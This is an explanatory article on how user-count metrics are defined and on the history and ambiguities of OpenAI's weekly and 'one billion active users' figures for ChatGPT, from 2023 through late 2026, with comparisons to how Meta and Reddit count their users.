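# How OpenAI's count of one billion active users was made, and how it compares with rivals' figures

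## What a count of active users measures

An active user is an account, device or person that did at least one qualifying action, such as sending a message or opening an app, in a stated period. Companies publish counts of active users to show how widely people use a product, and each company writes its own definition. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), a post of 31 July by Sarah Friar of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives a figure of "more than one billion active users". To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know the period, the qualifying action, the products included, the unit counted (a person, an account or a device) and the date. Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), published soon after, gives a period in the phrase "more than one billion weekly active users" but, like the earlier post, does not state the action, unit or date.

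The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies in the United States, has issued guidance on such metrics. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2020), the SEC generally expects a company that reports monthly active users or a similar metric to define it clearly, explain how it is calculated and say why it is useful to investors. Each company chooses its own definition, so two companies can follow the guidance fully and still publish numbers that are not comparable.

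### The five parts of a definition

Daily active users are those active within one day, weekly active users within seven days, and monthly active users within a month, which may be a calendar month or the last 28 or 30 days. Google's *User stickiness*, a help page for its web-measurement service, uses the last 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days. A single visit counts for longer when the window is longer. Someone who asks a chatbot one question on 1 March and never returns is included in the daily count for that day, in a rolling weekly count until 7 March, and in a rolling 30-day count until 30 March. According to Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect*, an essay on the app business, companies report monthly users sometimes for a calendar month and sometimes for a rolling window, but weekly users almost always for a rolling window. Calendar-month counts also cover slightly different lengths of time,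 since March has three more days than February.

The qualifying action is the least a user must do to be counted. David and Yi explain in *What are active users?* that it may be opening the site or app, doing one particular thing, or doing several. Suppose that in one week 100 people open a chatbot app, 80 of them send a message, and 50 send at least three. The app has 100, 80 or 50 weekly active users, depending on the definition. The discussion site Reddit counts anyone who visits one page or opens the app once, according to its *Q4 2025 Letter to shareholders*. Counts of active users also don't measure how heavily each person uses a product. If one message is enough to qualify, a programmer who sends 200 messages a day and a pupil who sends one a week each add one to the weekly total.

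Product scope, the set of products and access routes whose users a company counts, is harder to define for AI than for most software because the same model can sit behind many products. A firm might offer a chatbot, a coding tool and an API, which lets other companies build the firm's models into their own products. If a traveller asks a question of an airline's booking assistant that runs on the firm's model through the API, the traveller has used the model, perhaps without having heard of the firm. The firm could defend either counting or excluding that person. Embedded assistants, which are built into apps that people already use for something else, such as messaging, raise a similar difficulty. The app's owner might count everyone who opens the app, everyone who sees text that the assistant wrote, or only those who ask it something.

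A count of users also depends on whether the unit is a person, an account or a device. A woman who uses a private account and a work account on both her phone and her laptop is one person with two accounts and two devices. If a family of four shares one login on one tablet, four people have one account and one device between them. A count of accounts can therefore understate the number of people as well as overstate it, although companies' caveats tend to focus on overstatement. Reddit counts "uniques", which are users it can recognise by a unique identifier. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, tries the harder task of estimating how many separate people are behind the accounts.

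Research on chatbot logs suggests how much a count of users depends on the way each user is identified. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's conversations with chatbots change over time, uses two sets of data. In the logs of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a combination of account logins and cookies identifies each user. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the researchers had only a scrambled form of each user's internet address, plus a country and state, which they call far less reliable. Hundreds of people in an office or university may share one address. The researchers therefore removed addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. This excluded 3,099 supposed users, each of whom a simple count of addresses would have recorded as one person. Together they had produced 677,000 conversations,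 about 218 apiece.

The date matters because usage fluctuates, and a company can choose to report a peak, a snapshot or an average. If a product has 90 weekly users in twelve of a quarter's thirteen weeks and 120 in the week after a new release, its peak is 120, its end-of-quarter snapshot is 90 and its average is about 92. Reddit publishes an average. On each day of the quarter it counts the users of the trailing seven days, then it averages those daily counts. A company that announces it has passed a round number may be quoting its best week.

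Mobile Dev Memo argues that weekly figures are easier to inflate than monthly ones. A company could release a new model just before it reports, so that lapsed users come back to try it. The weekly count would rise proportionally more than the monthly count, which already includes many of those occasional users. The essay documents no case of a company doing this, but the possibility is a good reason to want the date of any weekly figure.

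### From weekly users to monthly users

Some companies report weekly users and others report monthly users, so comparing them requires converting one figure into the other. Two limits on this conversion apply to any product.

The monthly count can't be smaller than the count for a week inside that month, because anyone active during the week was also active during the month. This holds only if both counts use the same qualifying action, product scope and unit. It doesn't hold for a week outside the month, since a growing product's weekly figure for December can easily exceed its monthly figure for June.

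The upper limit comes from cutting 28 days into four separate weeks. Every monthly user was active in at least one of those weeks, so the monthly count cannot exceed the four weekly counts added together. If the weekly count holds steady at W, the sum is 4W, and the monthly count reaches it only if nobody who turns up in one week turns up in any other. In symbols, for a steady weekly count W and a 28-day monthly count M:

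W ≤ M ≤ 4W

A 30-day month slightly raises the maximum ratio of monthly to weekly users, to about 4.3 if one-time visitors arrive evenly through the week. Growth and decline change it more. If the weekly counts are 70, 80, 90 and 100, the monthly count is at most 340, or 3.4 times the latest week's count. If the weekly counts instead fall from 100 to 70 in the same steps, as might happen when a burst of publicity fades, the maximum is nearly 4.9 times the latest week's count.

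Real products fall somewhere between the limits, and people's habits decide where. Suppose a product has 100 users over four weeks. Sixty of them use it every week. The other 40 use it once in the four weeks, spread evenly, so that ten of them appear in each. Every week the company sees the 60 regulars and ten of the occasional users, which makes 70 weekly active users. Over the four weeks it sees everybody, which makes 100 monthly active users. The monthly-to-weekly ratio, monthly active users divided by weekly active users of the same product, is 100 ÷ 70, or 1.43. (The Google page turns the fraction upside down and would show 70 per cent, with a higher percentage suggesting that users keep coming back.)

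If instead only 20 people use the product every week and 80 use it once in the four weeks, each week brings the 20 regulars and 20 of the others. Weekly users fall to 40, monthly users stay at 100, and the ratio rises to 2.5. A company that reported only monthly users would show no change, although its weekly audience had shrunk by more than two fifths. Recruiting 40 more people who each come once in four weeks would add 40 to the monthly count but only 10 to the weekly one.

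Mobile Dev Memo makes the same point in terms of retention, the tendency of users to keep returning. When retention is low, people come and go during the month, so the monthly count rises relative to the weekly one. But the ratio can't show whether those people come back in later months. In the first version of the example, the 40 occasional users might be loyal people who need the product once a month, or people who try it once and never return, with 40 new people replacing them the next month. The ratio is 1.43 in both cases. Only a longer window would distinguish them, since over two months the first case has 100 users in total and the second has 140.

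If nothing else is known, a product with 100 weekly users could have anywhere from 100 to about 400 monthly users, and one with 100 monthly users could have anywhere from about 25 to 100 weekly users. Narrowing either range requires evidence about how often people use that particular product. A weekly-to-monthly ratio taken from another product reflects how often people use that other product.

### More than one product

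Companies with several products often publish a single total. Its size depends on the overlap:

combined users = users of A + users of B − users of both

If a chatbot has 80 weekly users and a coding tool has 30, the combined count is 80 if every user of the coding tool also uses the chatbot, 110 if none does, and 90 if 20 people use both. The total lies between the larger of the two counts and their sum. Similarly, when weekly counts are combined into a monthly count, the total lies between the largest weekly count and the sum of all the weekly counts.

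To publish a figure lower than the plain sum, a company has to recognise the same user in both places and count that user once, which is called deduplication. This is straightforward when one login opens every product, but without a common login the company has to estimate. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the SEC, describes how it does this. Meta wants the number of people who used at least one of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, but it does not require anyone to link accounts across them. Its machine-learning models look for accounts that probably belong to one person, using signals such as similar devices, internet addresses and user names, and Meta calibrates the models against user surveys. For WhatsApp, where encryption hides much of the activity, it relies mainly on phone numbers and device information. Meta publishes an error margin and warns that the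 true number may fall outside it. It also acknowledges that in some instances its measurements have exceeded estimates, based on third-party data, of the total number of people who could have been using its products.

If a company adds up the users of each of its products without removing duplicates, the total may be well above the number of people who use them. Adding up the users of rival chatbots to estimate how many people use AI may overcount in the same way, because many people try more than one.

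### Duplicate, logged-out and automated accounts

Three further problems can distort the user count of even a single product. Duplicate accounts inflate it, because a person with two accounts is counted twice. Use without an account can raise or lower it. A company that leaves out logged-out visitors misses some people, while one that tells them apart by browser or device counts the same person again on each new browser or device. Accounts run by software also inflate the count, because they don't represent additional people.

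Outsiders can seldom work out how much each of these matters, and companies differ in what they disclose. Reddit has reported logged-in and logged-out users separately but plans to phase out the split during 2026, because it says features such as instant personalisation blur the line between the two. Meta estimates once a year what share of its daily users have only "violating" accounts, a category that includes bots and spam. The estimate is based on reviewers' judgments of a limited sample of accounts, and it leaves out anyone who also has an active account that breaks no rules. Meta's published total still includes the users it estimates have only violating accounts, so a reader who wants a count without them has to subtract that share.

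## OpenAI's weekly figures for ChatGPT, 2023 to February 2026

OpenAI has announced ChatGPT's weekly active users at irregular intervals since November 2023, almost always as a round number. The table lists the main announcements up to February 2026. Quotations marked "press" are from a reporter or analyst, and the rest are from OpenAI or its staff.

| Date | Weekly users | Who gave the figure | Wording |
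|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | 100 million | Sam Altman, chief executive, at OpenAI's developer conference | "about 100 million weekly active users now on ChatGPT" |
| 29 August 2024 | 200 million | OpenAI; Taya Christianson, a spokesperson, confirmed it | Press: "more than 200 million weekly active users" |
| December 2024 | 300 million | OpenAI | Press: "300 million weekly active users" |
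| 20 February 2025 | 400 million | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer, in an interview with CNBC | Press: "400 Million Weekly Active Users" |
| 31 March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI, in a funding announcement | "the 500 million people who use ChatGPT every week" |
| 4 August 2025 | 700 million | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT | "on track to reach 700M weekly active users" |
| October 2025 | 800 million | OpenAI, at its developer conference | Press: "800MM WAU" |
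| 27 February 2026 | 900 million | OpenAI, in a funding announcement | "more than 900M weekly active users" |

Four of the eight entries are based on OpenAI's own statements. Altman's is in a transcript of his conference speech, *CHATGPT is changing the world* (2023), and Brady (2023) reported the same number a day later in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*. OpenAI published the figure of 500 million in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) and the figure of 900 million in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Turley's statement on his blog.

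The other four figures come from press reports. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, traces the 200 million figure to the news site Axios and to Christianson's confirmation to The Verge. The 300 million figure appears in Windows Central's *ChatGPT surpasses 300 million weekly users* and in Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman says '10% of the world now uses our systems a lot'*, which dates it to December. Lightcap's figure comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap Says Company Reaches 400 Million Weekly Active Users*, and the October figure comes from Mobile Dev Memo.

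The wording affects what each figure means. Altman said "about" 100 million, so the true count could have been higher or lower, whereas "more than" sets a minimum. Turley was forecasting the total for a week that had just begun. The March 2025 phrase, read literally, describes people who come back week after week, a smaller group than the users of any single week. But OpenAI very probably meant the ordinary weekly count, since Turley later used the same 500 million as a starting point.

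These figures are weekly, but they are easily mistaken for monthly ones. PYMNTS used "weekly" in its headline but then wrote that Lightcap's "monthly active user figure" had climbed 33 per cent from December's 300 million. A 33 per cent rise from 300 million gives 400 million, so Lightcap was evidently comparing one weekly count with another. As Nolan notes, ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, the milestone that made it famous as the fastest-growing app in history. Altman's figure of 100 million weekly users came nine months later.

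Turley said 700 million was four times the level of a year earlier, which implies roughly 175 million weekly users in early August 2024. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year* quotes a CNBC report that the count had grown 2.5 times in the year before that, which implies about 70 million in August 2023. Neither estimate is in the table, but both fit the announced figures reasonably well.

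The pace of growth varied a great deal. ChatGPT added about ten million weekly users a month between November 2023 and August 2024, but grew from 400 to 500 million in only 39 days, from 20 February to 31 March 2025. The last 100 million in the table took nearly five months, though most of that growth seems to have come by mid-December, when the count was "nearly 900 million" according to a report in The Information cited by Mobile Dev Memo. OpenAI first used the 900 million figure publicly on 27 February 2026, according to Goodwin's *OpenAI: ChatGPT now has 900 million weekly active users*. OpenAI (2026) still wrote "more than 900 million" when it announced the close of its funding round on 31 March.

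Growth had probably slowed over that winter, though "more than 900 million" could mean 901 million or 990 million. In January, Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that weekly and daily users were both still reaching all-time highs, but gave no numbers. Palazzolo and Woo later reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

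*The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth of ChatGPT's web traffic between November 2024 and November 2025 at about 1.5 times, while OpenAI's count of weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suggests that people may have moved from the website to the phone app, which the traffic data do not cover. That is plausible, given that the app was downloaded 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, and it would make website visits a poor check on a count of users.

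### A tenth of the world

In April 2025 a much larger figure, about 800 million users, began to circulate. Altman had told Chris Anderson of TED, the conference organiser, that "something like 10% of the world uses our systems a lot", and Nolan calculated the figure as a tenth of the world's population. In the same interview Anderson disclosed that Altman had spoken backstage of the user base doubling within weeks. Altman objected that the comment had been private.

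Others repeated the 800 million figure without its qualifications. *ChatGPT's path to 1 billion users*, an article by the market research firm EMARKETER, changes "our systems" to "the platform" and omits "a lot". But it also gives OpenAI's figure of 500 million, which it calls the most consistent one for weekly users.

Altman didn't specify a period or what counted as use, and "our systems" might include people who reach OpenAI's models through other companies' products. If "something like 10%" means anything from 8 to 12 per cent, the total could be from about 650 million to nearly a billion. The total also depends on whom "the world" includes. A tenth of all 8.2 billion people is 820 million, but a tenth of the roughly 5.8 billion adults is 580 million, not far above the figure OpenAI had published less than two weeks earlier.

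A stronger reason to leave Altman's April figure of 800 million out of the weekly series is that it conflicts with later announcements. Turley celebrated reaching 700 million weekly users in August, which would have been a fall from 800 million, and OpenAI didn't announce 800 million until October. Altman may have been using a monthly count, a count across several products, or a rough impression.

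OpenAI also left out the time period on 22 July 2025, when it wrote that "over half a billion people" actively used its AI tools, "especially" ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). Its statement a year later that it had a billion active users has the same gaps.

### What counts as active

None of the announcements in the table defines an active user. The closest thing to a definition comes from OpenAI Signals, a set of usage statistics from the company's economists. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), published on 30 June, counts people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month. The value for June 2026 therefore covers 25 to 31 May.

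Under this rule, sending a single message makes someone an active user, but opening the app to reread an old conversation does not. The fixed date also prevents choosing a week with unusually high usage. A new model released on the 10th of a month raises the next value only if the people it attracts are still sending messages in the month's last seven days.

The Signals data cover only part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI's regional counts of weekly users exclude under-18s and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) limits the dataset to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves. This excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also lists education products as excluded.

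OpenAI has not said that its headline figure follows the same rules, and it apparently differs in at least one respect. CNBC reported that the 700 million figure covered every version of ChatGPT, including the Enterprise, Team and Edu plans. The difference is probably small, because OpenAI had five million paying business users at the time, or 0.7 per cent of 700 million. In February 2026 it had more than nine million, about 1 per cent of 900 million. OpenAI separately reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users that month. Even if none of them were already counted in the 900 million, adding them would raise it by less than 0.2 per cent.

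Leaving out under-18s could change the count far more. If they made up a tenth of 900 million weekly users, excluding them would remove 90 million people, nearly the difference between one headline figure and the next. OpenAI doesn't give their share, and readers can't work it out by subtraction because the charts of weekly users show growth relative to July 2023, not the number of users.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by economists at OpenAI and two universities, traces the growth of the consumer product from its launch to July 2025. It reports that by then 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. It describes these users as around 10 per cent of the world's adults, although 700 million is closer to 12 per cent of the 5.8 billion total. The paper's 700 million refers to the consumer product, while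 CNBC's refers to all versions of ChatGPT. Both can be right, because a few million business users make little difference to a rounded figure.

To study what people ask ChatGPT for, the economists analysed messages from a narrower group. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a random sample of 1.58 million messages from logged-in adults on consumer plans. Those limits apply to the sample, so they don't show that the total of 700 million excludes logged-out visitors or counts a person with two accounts only once.

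Two older monthly figures give another reason not to assume that OpenAI has always counted users the same way. Willison (2024) quotes a news report on company documents that said about 350 million people used OpenAI's services each month as of June 2024, up from around 100 million in March. Yet Altman had already announced about 100 million *weekly* users in November 2023. A monthly count can't be smaller than the count for any week within that month, so either weekly use had not grown by March and almost every monthly user came every week, or weekly use had fallen, or the two counts followed different rules. The last explanation seems the most likely, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm it.

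### Why weekly?

The documents suggest that OpenAI could have published monthly figures, as most consumer technology companies do. Eric Seufert, the app-industry analyst behind Mobile Dev Memo, gives four reasons it might prefer not to.

The first is that a weekly figure prevents direct comparison. Seufert knows of only one other consumer product of similar scale with a weekly count, Apple's App Store, which had 813 million weekly visitors according to a paper of June 2025. OpenAI is less unusual than this suggests, since Reddit also publishes weekly users, but comparing ChatGPT with a product that has monthly figures still requires converting one into the other. OpenAI itself used monthly measures to show its lead. Its announcement of 31 March 2026 claimed six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, though these measures don't count users.

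Seufert's second reason is that dividing the same revenue by a larger number of users gives less revenue per user. Friar put OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Spread over 800 million weekly users, $20 billion comes to $25 each. If there were 1.5 monthly users for every weekly one, that would fall to about $17 per monthly user, and if there were two, to $12.50. Seufert expects the gap between weekly and monthly users to be wide because he thinks many people use ChatGPT on and off during a month. These per-user figures are all too high for ChatGPT alone, because the revenue includes sales to developers and businesses.

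Seufert draws a third reason from this, which is that weekly figures can hide saturation, the point at which a product is running out of new people to reach. He assumes that a consumer app can reach at most four billion people. A product with one billion weekly users then seems to have room to quadruple. But if it has two billion monthly users, it already reaches half of the possible audience and can only double. If it has 1.25 billion monthly users, it reaches less than a third of that audience, and the weekly figure hides rather little.

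The last reason is that product launches raise a weekly count by a larger percentage than a monthly one. For example, a chatbot might have 900 million weekly and 1.8 billion monthly users when a new model brings back 90 million people who had not used it the week before. If 60 million of them had already used it earlier in the month, the weekly count rises by 10 per cent, but the monthly count gains only the other 30 million, or less than 2 per cent.

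Seufert compares such users to people who resubscribe to a streaming service whenever a new series appears. The service has to keep paying for new series to win them back. The equivalent for a chatbot is a model update that may cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, and most of the people who return for it pay nothing.

The spring of 2025 may not fit this pattern. ChatGPT's fastest recorded growth came around the release of an image generator that became popular for imitating the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, and Altman said that a million people had signed up in one hour. The weekly count would have been hard to raise to 700 million by August if many of them had left. However, OpenAI published no precise weekly figure between the spring surge and August, so a dip in May or June could have gone unseen.

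Much of Seufert's argument is inference. Monthly users must be at least as numerous as weekly ones, and counting more users lowers revenue per user. But he has no company figures to support his view that ChatGPT's retention is "likely quite low", and the two billion monthly users and the ceiling of four billion are hypothetical. (Research firms have since estimated the monthly-to-weekly ratio.) He also has no statement from OpenAI about its motives. Saturation can hardly explain why the company began to report weekly users in November 2023, when it had 100 million of them, though it might be a reason to keep reporting them now.

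There is also a good case for the weekly count, which Seufert accepts is not an illegitimate measure. It is a stricter test of regular use than a monthly count, because any given week's count misses most of the people who come only once a month. It also gave OpenAI a smaller number to report. With 800 million weekly users in October 2025, OpenAI needed only 1.25 monthly users for each weekly one to announce a billion monthly users. A company that cared only about the headline number would have been tempted to do so. The more people use ChatGPT on and off, as Seufert supposes they do, the larger the monthly figure OpenAI could have reported.

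The weekly count is stricter but still lenient. If the headline count works as the Signals count does, it includes anyone who sent one message in seven days, and the average of 26 messages a week doesn't show how many people sent only one. A count of daily users would be stricter. Friar's remark about record highs shows that OpenAI tracks daily users, but the company did not publish the number alongside its weekly figures.

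## OpenAI's statement of July 2026 and what followed

In its announcements up to February 2026, OpenAI nearly always specified that its user counts were weekly and for ChatGPT. On 31 July 2026 it gave a count without specifying either: "Our models now reach more than one billion active users". The count appears in *Building abundant intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, that is mainly about making AI cheaper to run. Friar also mentions more than two million businesses in the same sentence, then describes how people's use of ChatGPT grows in the months after they sign up.

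That wording specifies none of the five parts of a definition. It gives no period, qualifying action, unit or date, and only the phrase "our models" hints at the product scope. Earlier announcements counted the users of a product, whereas a count of everyone the models reach, taken literally, would include people who encounter them only in other companies' apps.

Journalists filled the gaps in different ways. The news agency AFP reported that the figure covers all of OpenAI's interfaces, chiefly ChatGPT but also Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer product that carries out multi-step tasks across a person's files and apps. AFP's story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), gives no source for this, and Friar's post doesn't state it. The nearest support is the sentence at the end of the preceding paragraph, which lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex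 and the API as sources of demand that help OpenAI decide where to add capacity. AFP's list is the same without the API. AFP may have asked OpenAI or inferred the scope from that sentence.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) gave the same scope three days later, again without a source, and replaced "active users" with "people". In South Korea, 문's *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (2026) treated the billion as the next of ChatGPT's weekly user figures, after 900 million in February.

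### The missed target

On the evening of 28 July, three days before Friar's post, The Information published the story by Palazzolo and Woo about OpenAI missing its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Information reported that ChatGPT was "on the precipice" of one billion weekly active users, citing information that OpenAI had shared internally.

News reports soon made the timing less clear. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* presents the milestone as reached in its headline, but its first line describes ChatGPT as only "about to" reach it. AFP wrote that OpenAI had expected to reach the milestone "earlier this year", which makes the delay sound shorter than it was.

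ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users in mid-December 2025, so OpenAI probably missed its target of a billion by New Year by about a tenth. The target was already steep by October, when ChatGPT had 800 million users and OpenAI needed another 200 million in under three months. TNW cites competition from Google's Gemini and cheaper Chinese models, and the Korean report cites Google and Anthropic, but neither gives data on people leaving ChatGPT for a rival. Many people use more than one chatbot, so a rival can gain users without ChatGPT losing any.

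The timing is relevant to Friar's sentence. If The Information was right, ChatGPT's weekly count was slightly below a billion in the last days of July, and OpenAI announced a figure of more than a billion almost immediately afterward.

### What the billion could have been

Friar may have meant weekly users of ChatGPT, as in OpenAI's earlier announcements. If so, ChatGPT must have reached a billion within about three days of The Information's story, or a little longer if the internal data were already some days old. Growing from "more than 900 million" on 27 February to a billion in early August would mean adding at most 100 million users in about 160 days, or about 600,000 a day. At that rate, ChatGPT would have added about two million users in three days, so it would have needed at least 998 million on 28 July. Growth may have been faster than average in July, since OpenAI released its GPT-5.6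 models early that month.

Accounts of when ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users fit this reading less well, because they put it in August. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, OpenAI itself gave that month. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, a comparison of how fast AI assistants and social apps grew, found reports ranging from 6 August to a mid-August snapshot, which OpenAI confirmed on 8 September. If ChatGPT passed a billion only in August, Friar's figure of 31 July was either slightly premature or a count of something wider. But the reported dates may be when somebody announced the milestone, which can be later than when ChatGPT reached it.

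Counting more products would be enough to close the gap if it was small. AFP's list consisted of ChatGPT and two products that OpenAI brands as agents, Codex and ChatGPT Work. The agents had few weekly users, but the number was rising fast. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), dated 2 June, reported more than five million for Codex. TNW's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives six million for Codex on 12 July and roughly eight million a few days later, then ten million for Codex and ChatGPT Work together by 21 July. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's coding and work products at 20 million in mid-August.

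Ten million is 1 per cent of a billion, and 20 million is 2 per cent. The agents could have added that many users at most, and only if none of their users also used ChatGPT in the same week. The overlap must be large, because ChatGPT Work is a mode within ChatGPT and an ordinary count of ChatGPT's users would probably include its users already. Programmers who run Codex from a command line and never open the chatbot are more likely to have added to the count.

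How many extra users OpenAI needed to reach a billion on 31 July depends on when ChatGPT passed that number and how fast it was growing. Linear interpolation between the 21 July and mid-August counts puts the agents at about 14 million weekly users on 31 July. If ChatGPT was gaining 600,000 users a day and passed a billion on 6 August, it was about four million short on 31 July, and including the agents would close the gap if at least two in seven of their users were not already counted. If it passed a billion on 15 August, it was about nine million short, and nearly two thirds of the agents' users would have to be people not already counted. If ChatGPT was already growing by 100 million users a month, as an OpenAI executive later described, it was at least 20 million short, which is more than the agents' total users.

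The July sentence could therefore be counting users of all OpenAI's products, but only on fairly favourable assumptions. That reading does explain why Friar used "models" rather than "ChatGPT". Which of the two readings is right hardly matters when comparing OpenAI with a rival, because on either one ChatGPT's weekly users are within about 2 per cent of a billion.

A monthly period would matter far more. With 990 million weekly users, a monthly-to-weekly ratio of 1.25 gives about 1.24 billion monthly users, and a ratio of 1.5 gives nearly 1.5 billion. Both are "more than one billion", but a company with 1.24 billion users would normally say 1.2 billion. A monthly total only just above a billion would require a ratio of about 1.01. In a model like the one used earlier, where everyone comes either every week or once in four weeks, about 99 of every 100 monthly users would have to come every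 week. Even a habit-forming app is unlikely to have users this regular, and an app that people consult when a question occurs to them is less likely to.

A monthly billion would also have been old news, since by February OpenAI needed only 1.11 monthly users for every weekly user to reach it. In June, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* had reported, from the research firm Sensor Tower's estimates, that the app alone had a billion monthly users. This argument assumes that Friar was announcing something recent. AFP and TechRepublic both called the figure a milestone, but Friar didn't, and she might have used an old, safe minimum in a passing remark. A monthly count is therefore possible, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would have switched from weekly to monthly users, which normally gives a larger number, and then reported such a low figure.

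### People who use the models through other companies

The API could add more users to the count than Codex and ChatGPT Work could. Sacra lists the note-taking app Notion, Salesforce's business software and Microsoft's search engine Bing among the products with features that run on OpenAI's models. Someone who asks Notion to summarise a page has, in Friar's words, been reached by an OpenAI model. If, hypothetically, 100 million people a week used such features and a tenth of them didn't use ChatGPT that week, including them would add ten million users, easily enough to close a small gap. OpenAI has published no count of these people.

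There are practical reasons to doubt that OpenAI included them. A developer's software sends requests to the API under the developer's account, so ten thousand requests might come from ten thousand people or from one automated job. Even where a developer passes on an identifier for each user, OpenAI would have to work out which of those users also have ChatGPT accounts. It could estimate the overlap, as Meta does for its apps, but it has not described a method for doing so.

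In the next post, *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar writes that more than a billion people use "our products", and then that developers "extend our reach further" by building their own applications. "Further" suggests that the billion does not include the people who use those applications. But the post dates from September, and Friar had replaced "models" with "products" by then, so it is weak evidence of what "models" meant in July.

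Friar's figure was most likely a weekly count of about a billion users, nearly all of them on ChatGPT, and it probably excluded people who use the models only through other companies' products. The evidence does not show whether ChatGPT alone had passed a billion by that day.

### Later statements

OpenAI and its staff repeated or updated the figure at least six times before early December, and its scope changed several times. In the table, "press" marks figures from journalists' reports of what OpenAI or its staff said.

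| Date (2026) | Number of users | Product | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | "more than one billion active users" | "Our models" | Not stated |
| 6 August | "more than 1 billion people" | ChatGPT | Not stated |
| 31 August | "more than 1 billion weekly active users" | ChatGPT | Week |
| 8 September | "more than one billion weekly active users" | "Our products" | Week |
| 29 September | "our collective 1.2B weekly users" | Not stated | Week |
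| 2 November | 1.2 billion (press) | ChatGPT | Week |
| 2 December | More than 1.2 billion (press) | ChatGPT | Week |

Six days after Friar's post, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which introduced statistics on ChatGPT use by country, referred to "more than 1 billion people" who were putting ChatGPT to work. This wording attributes the whole billion to ChatGPT and describes it as a number of people. But the figure isn't among the statistics from Signals that *From asking to doing* presents, which cover only individuals' plans. It may be Friar's figure reworded. Because the sentence gives no time period, it can't establish that ChatGPT had a billion *weekly* users by 6 August, though some of the reports with that date probably relied on it.

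OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a post of 31 August about advertising, contains the first of the company's own statements in the table to specify both product and period. According to the post, advertising helps pay for free access to ChatGPT, which has "more than 1 billion weekly active users". The audience for such a post includes potential advertisers, who care more about how many people use ChatGPT itself than how many OpenAI's models reach elsewhere.

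On 8 September Friar returned to a wider scope, in a sentence with almost the same structure as the one in July. It begins "Our products reach more than one billion weekly active users" and then gives the number of businesses, by then 2.5 million. Apart from that number, the main changes are "products" for "models" and the addition of "weekly". The similarity is good evidence that Friar had a weekly count in mind both times, but it isn't conclusive. Friar could have used a monthly count in July and added "weekly" once the weekly count had also passed a billion.

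OpenAI gave its next figure on 29 September at DevDay, its developer conference. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) told developers that they could launch new experiences in ChatGPT to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". "Collective" could mean the users of all OpenAI's products together, with or without deduplication, or the users whom OpenAI and its developers would now share. The reference to ChatGPT suggests that most or all of the 1.2 billion are its users. The Japanese version, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives a total of 1.2 billion users but omits "weekly", so its figure, like the one in July, has no stated period.

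News reports attributed the figure to ChatGPT without explaining how they had resolved the ambiguity. *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian agency ПРАЙМ, reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and quoted OpenAI's sentence without "collective". In China, 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) cited OpenAI data showing more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 35 million for ChatGPT Work and Codex. If "collective" meant all products, the two agents could account for at most 3 per cent of the total. Subtracting all 35 million would leave 1.165 billion, which still rounds to 1.2 billion.

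Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, gave the next figure to Alex Kantrowitz of the newsletter Big Technology. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) places the conversation at an OpenAI event in New York on 2 November. According to Free Press Journal, Fry said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and had gained roughly 100 million in each of the previous two 30-day periods. That is about five times the average pace between February and early August.

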